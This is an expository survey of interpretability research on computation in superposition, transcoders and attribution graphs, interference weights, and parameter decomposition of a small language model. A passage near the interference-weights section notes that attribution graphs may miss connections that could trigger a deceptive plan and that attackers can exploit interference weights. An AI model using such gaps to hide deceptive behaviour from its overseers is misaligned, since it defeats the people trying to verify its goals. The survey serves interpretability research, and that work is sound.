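In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues describe how to compute the ANDs of pairs of features with fewer than one neuron per pair. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of a pair, we average the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

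For example, if there are 10,000 neurons and each neuron's subset includes each feature with probability 0.1, about 100 neurons contain both "Michael" and "Jordan". When only these two features are active, all 100 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. When "Michael" and "Phelps" are active instead, a neuron in this group fires only if its subset also contains "Phelps", so the average is about 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 easily separates the two cases. Each neuron takes part in nearly 5,000 of the 499,500 pairwise ANDs, but with this many neurons, it is extremely unlikely that any AND will be wrong for any two active features.

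The method depends on sparsity because each additional active feature raises the false readings by about 0.1. If "Michael" and five other features are active, but not "Jordan", the reading for "Michael Jordan" is about 0.5, and the threshold no longer works.

In theory, much greater savings are possible for very large numbers of features, but the guarantees can be useless at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues note that one of the bounds grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, which is 25 billion for a million features. They also report a result by Hänni and colleagues that a wide enough layer with suitable random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. A probe that reads "Michael AND Jordan" from a model's neurons therefore does not show that the model learned to compute it.

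### A limit on computing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how few neurons a network needs to compute an ordered list of *N* ANDs when at most two inputs are active at once. They required the inputs and outputs to be in superposition too, as they might be when layers pass information through a residual stream that holds more features than it has dimensions.

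Their network does this without errors, using a fixed number of layers and about √*N* log *N* neurons in each. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. Both inputs of the AND feed every neuron in the set, and subtracting 1 leaves a positive value only if both are active. The next step averages over each set to reduce the interference from overlapping sets, and stores the results in superposition again. Thresholds then remove the remaining noise, so the output is clean enough to feed another network of the same kind. Inputs that take part in more than *N*^(1/4) ANDs would cause too much overlap, so the construction handles them separately.

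Their lower bound comes from counting. *N* ANDs can be listed in *N*! orders, and the network must be able to produce any of these lists when only its parameters change. Each list needs different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(*N*!) bits. For a million ANDs, this is 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, a single square matrix would need about 1,520 neurons on each side to hold them. In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter needs at least about √(*N* log *N*) neurons per layer. Equivalently, *n* neurons per layer can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* ANDs, whereas the number of features a vector can store may grow exponentially with its width if few are active.

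The bound still holds if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, as long as that share is below one half. However, it depends on assumptions that may not fit a language model:

- The network must be able to produce every ordered list. As Shi and colleagues stress, a network that only ever computes one particular list may need fewer neurons. The all-pairs design computes a fixed set of ANDs, so it does not contradict the bound.
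- The order of the outputs matters. If any order will do and some errors are acceptable, the proof requires only about *N* bits.
- The features are either on or off, and very sparse. Extending the construction to *v* active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about *v*2^*v* log *M*, where *M* is the number of inputs. With ten active inputs, *v*2^*v* alone is more than 10,000.

The result is good evidence that computing takes more room than storing, but it does not give a feature count for any real model. It also suggests that parameter count is a better guide than activation width to how much a network can compute.

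How a study counts errors also matters. If a layer computes 499,500 ANDs and each is wrong once in 100,000 inputs, a typical input produces about five wrong answers. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) therefore argues that a claim of computation in superposition should state which error guarantee it meets, since a layer with a low average error can still make a mistake on most inputs. It adds that having fewer neurons than features does not show which mechanism the layer uses.

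### A toy network that only appeared to compute in superposition

None of these constructions shows that ordinary training finds such solutions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to be an example. It had 50 neurons and was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at once. With one neuron per input, it could have computed 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignored the rest. Its error was lower than that strategy would give, so it appeared to be sharing neurons among all 100 inputs.

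Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network stored its inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Because these directions overlapped slightly, each input leaked into the outputs for the others, and the neurons had to correct the leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

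*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where the matrix *M* describes the leakage. The network could reduce its error by fitting *Mx*, without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

When they removed the leakage, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with leakage also lost its advantage immediately when they continued training it on clean targets, so the leakage had not simply helped training find a better solution. Larger leakage increased the advantage, up to a point. They did not fully reverse-engineer the network, but these results are strong evidence that its low error did not come from computation in superposition.

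Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then changed the training loss in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. On clean targets, training with the usual squared error again produced a network that computed half of the 100 ReLUs and ignored the rest. Training with the fourth power of the error produced a network that computed all of them about equally well.

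An example shows why the power matters. Suppose a network can either compute one output perfectly and have an error of 1 on another, or have an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, which favours ignoring one output. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours sharing. In the experiment, every power tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

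They also found that each input to the new network activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, that each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets, and that the output weights approximately invert the input weights. To test this, they moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another, and the network's largest output became the one for the second input every time. Given the sets, describing the weights with just three numbers raised the loss to only 1.13 times the original, whereas ignoring half the inputs raised it to about 28 times.

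This is convincing evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and others have also found output channels in small networks trained on ANDs. But language models minimise the negative log probability of the next token, which is neither a squared error nor a fourth power, and nobody has shown which solution this loss favours. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites a study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that found signs of error correction for individual features in large language models. Linsefors had argued that such correction would probably not be worthwhile.

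Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers on the toy network, and the later two correct a claim made in the first.

### Replacing an MLP block with a sparse one

Replacing part of a trained model with something easier to follow can help in studying its computation. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a few active latents to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Each latent reads the residual stream with its own weights and writes to it along one direction.

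This makes it possible to calculate how one latent affects another. If latent A writes along *d*, and latent B in a later layer reads with the weights *e*, then A adds *z* × (*e* · *d*) to B's reading, where *z* is A's value. For example, if *z* is 2 and the dot product is 0.5, A adds 1. The same calculation works for MLP neurons, but a transcoder usually has far fewer active units to follow.

A single feature's effect often builds up over several layers, and separate transcoders for each layer would represent it with a chain of redundant latents. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting each latent write to its own layer and all later ones.

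An attribution graph uses these calculations to trace one output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the candidate next words, and its edges show how much each node contributes to another. It also has error nodes for the part of each MLP block's output that the transcoder failed to predict, so the contributions add up to what the model actually computed on that prompt. Researchers then remove the nodes and edges that contribute little. The standard method takes as given which tokens attend to which, so it does not explain why they do.

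### Testing the graphs on a known mechanism

In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out how the smallest GPT-2 model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain MLP neurons lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones. A good tracing method should rediscover this mechanism.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) tried this approach with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 latents, or 49,152 per layer. The researchers built the graph for the 1711 sentence, selected the latents that contributed most to the most likely answers, and measured how each one affected every possible answer for every starting year.

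The most influential ones did favour larger numbers. One was active in ordinary text just before the largest year in a series, including one year written in Roman numerals. But its direct effect hardly depended on the starting year. It favoured year endings above 60 even when the war began in 1790, so by itself it would raise the score of 1762 as an end date. The effects of the neurons that Hanna and colleagues found depended much more clearly on the starting year.

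Other latents affected the answer only for a narrow range of starting years, one between 06 and 14 and another only at 11. This looks more like a table of special cases than a general comparison. It also resembles the way sparse autoencoders cut a curved feature into tiles, although Goodfire did not test that explanation.

The graph also contained parts that the earlier study had not reported. One latent raised the scores of even years when the starting year was odd. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Another influential latent favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

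I think this was a partial success. The method found relevant parts with much less work than the original study took, but it described the mechanism less cleanly. Some of the mess may come from choosing the latents with a single prompt. The transcoder study also measured the latents' direct contributions one at a time and did not intervene on GPT-2 to check them, so the special cases could come from the transcoder rather than from GPT-2.

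### Connections that exist only because directions overlap

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. To describe the whole network, we would need the connections between all features, including those inactive on that prompt. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) argues that superposition makes this much harder, even if we know every feature direction.

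The earlier triangle of "French", "dog" and "question" shows the problem. Suppose a circuit should simply pass each feature on. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with weight 1 and to the others with weight 0. But the connection between two features is the dot product of one feature's writing direction with the other's reading direction, and in the triangle the table of connections is

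| | French | dog | question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **French** | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **dog** | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **question** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The six negative entries are interference weights. They affect the output but serve no purpose, and a model with enough dimensions would not have them. Someone reading the table might wrongly conclude that the model learned that French texts rarely mention dogs.

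Olah and colleagues trained the toy model from 2022 with 100 features, each active 2% of the time, in 20 dimensions. They treated the products of the writing and reading weights as connections between features, then compared two copies trained from different random starts. The connections from each feature to itself were clearly positive in both copies. The other connections in one copy were unrelated to those in the other, as expected of noise.

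A similar pattern had appeared in the small language model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, but there the weakest useful connections were about as large as the strongest interference, so ignoring small weights would not separate the two. A second toy model, which put 128 features into 16 dimensions and had to combine the features instead of copying them, reproduced this overlap.

A more reliable test is to remove a connection and see whether the loss rises. This is practical in a toy model, but two layers with ten million features each would have 100 trillion connections to test. Olah and colleagues also tried indicators that take less computation, such as a connection's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. These were better at finding the most important connections than at finding every useful one.

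Attribution graphs largely avoid the problem because they only include features active on the prompt. That was a major reason Anthropic's researchers developed them. But checking whether anything could trigger a deceptive plan requires knowing about inputs nobody has tried, and graphs for familiar prompts may omit the relevant connection.

Whether researchers can ignore interference weights depends on their purpose. Training did not produce these weights for a purpose, so they should matter less for understanding the model's goals. But an attacker can exploit them, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues lean towards ignoring them in alignment work but are not fully convinced. Their note is informal, and they have low confidence in all of its claims.

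### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition works directly on the model's weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads one direction *v* and writes one direction *u*. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can represent computation in superposition. Infinitely many such sums exist, and the method looks for one in which the model needs only a few subcomponents on any input.

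Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), define "needs" by removal. They train a small auxiliary network to predict an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. During training, they multiply every subcomponent by

*g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays unchanged. One with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and fully absent. The training objective has three aims: the subcomponents must add up to the original weights, the model must give its usual output under these random removals, and the importances should be as small as possible.

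The method removes unimportant subcomponents at random because removing them all at once can hide some that the model uses. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so the model is using both. Random removal detects this. It also keeps the method from creating a separate subcomponent for every training text, since many of these would be partly switched on at the wrong time and corrupt the output.

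SPD worked well on small networks with known mechanisms. In a toy model with five features in two dimensions, it found one subcomponent for each feature, in almost exactly the right direction and with the right size. When Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted a layer that passed the two-dimensional vector on unchanged, SPD split that layer into two subcomponents, whereas a transcoder could have kept splitting it into more and more latents.

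They also tested SPD on the compressed-computation network. It split the input weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, which matched how the network used its neurons. However, Bhagat and colleagues' work casts doubt on whether this network is an example of computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test decomposition methods on their own network, whose mechanism they mostly understand.

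### From toy networks to a language model

In May 2026, Goodfire published the first decomposition of a complete language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and a stream of 768 dimensions. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), differs from SPD in two main ways. Besides removing subcomponents at random, VPD searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. It also penalises subcomponents that the model needs very often, which encourages the decomposition to split those that perform two functions.

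The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embeddings. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. The table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model's predictions.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
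| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the rest randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 subcomponents give a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model had passed 2.94 after an eighth of its training, so the subcomponents leave out much of what it learned later.

The deliberate removals are a harder test. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero if two models make identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 25 after 160 steps, when the predictions had little in common with the original ones. It may be unreasonable to expect complete resistance, because a search can combine many small interference effects in ways that would never occur in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough, but they think their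 decomposition should have more.

Other results are more encouraging. When the researchers varied the number of subcomponents allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count, while the number of active transcoder latents grew with dictionary size. This suggests that VPD avoids feature splitting. When the researchers excluded very low importances, an AI judge found the texts on which a subcomponent mattered about as coherent as those for ordinary transcoder latents.

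VPD also reproduced the model more accurately than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This comparison gave VPD an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train on each block's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead.

VPD's clearest advantage is in analyzing attention. Researchers usually study one attention head at a time, but a single operation can involve several heads. VPD splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. In the second layer, for example, one pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing most others had little effect. Another pair connects "it" with forms of "to be", as in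 "it is".

As a practical test, the researchers edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons such as ":" with "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers admit they picked a favourable case. With only ten examples, fine-tuning did better near the emoticons but caused more change in other text.

### What the methods assume and what they cost

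| Method | Assumption about superposition | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The stream is a sum of a few active directions | One dictionary per layer, and further experiments to learn how the model uses it |
| Transcoders with attribution graphs | A wider, sparser block computes the same thing as the MLP block | Dictionaries for every layer, and a new graph for every prompt |
| Parameter decomposition | The weights are a sum of simple parts, and each input needs only a few | Training on the whole model at once, so far with only 67 million parameters |

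Transcoders assume more about the form of the computation than parameter decomposition does. They replace the model's neurons with a much wider block, which can learn to produce similar outputs by a different method. The narrow latents in the GPT-2 replication may be an example. Parameter decomposition keeps the original architecture and nonlinearities, so its components are at least parts of the model itself.

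However, VPD requires more complicated training. The VPD run used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model, and each step ran the model several times. The auxiliary network that predicts the subcomponents' importances is also wider than the model and takes the activations of all the model's layers as input. A circuit made of VPD subcomponents therefore still relies on an unexplained network to determine which subcomponents matter.

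VPD does not yet fully explain the computation either. Bushnaq and colleagues also draw attribution graphs, which show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another but not the rule that connects them. We therefore cannot calculate the model's output from the graph alone. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that circuits the model uses at every token would be hard to separate with this method.

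Even the assumption that weights are a sum of components may fail. Olah and colleagues give the example of a layer that has to double two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension, as in *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If we gave each feature its own component with a weight of 2, the components would add up to 4, which is not the model's weight. One shared component gives the correct sum but serves two unrelated features. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of something similar in some of their decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when its input was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative.
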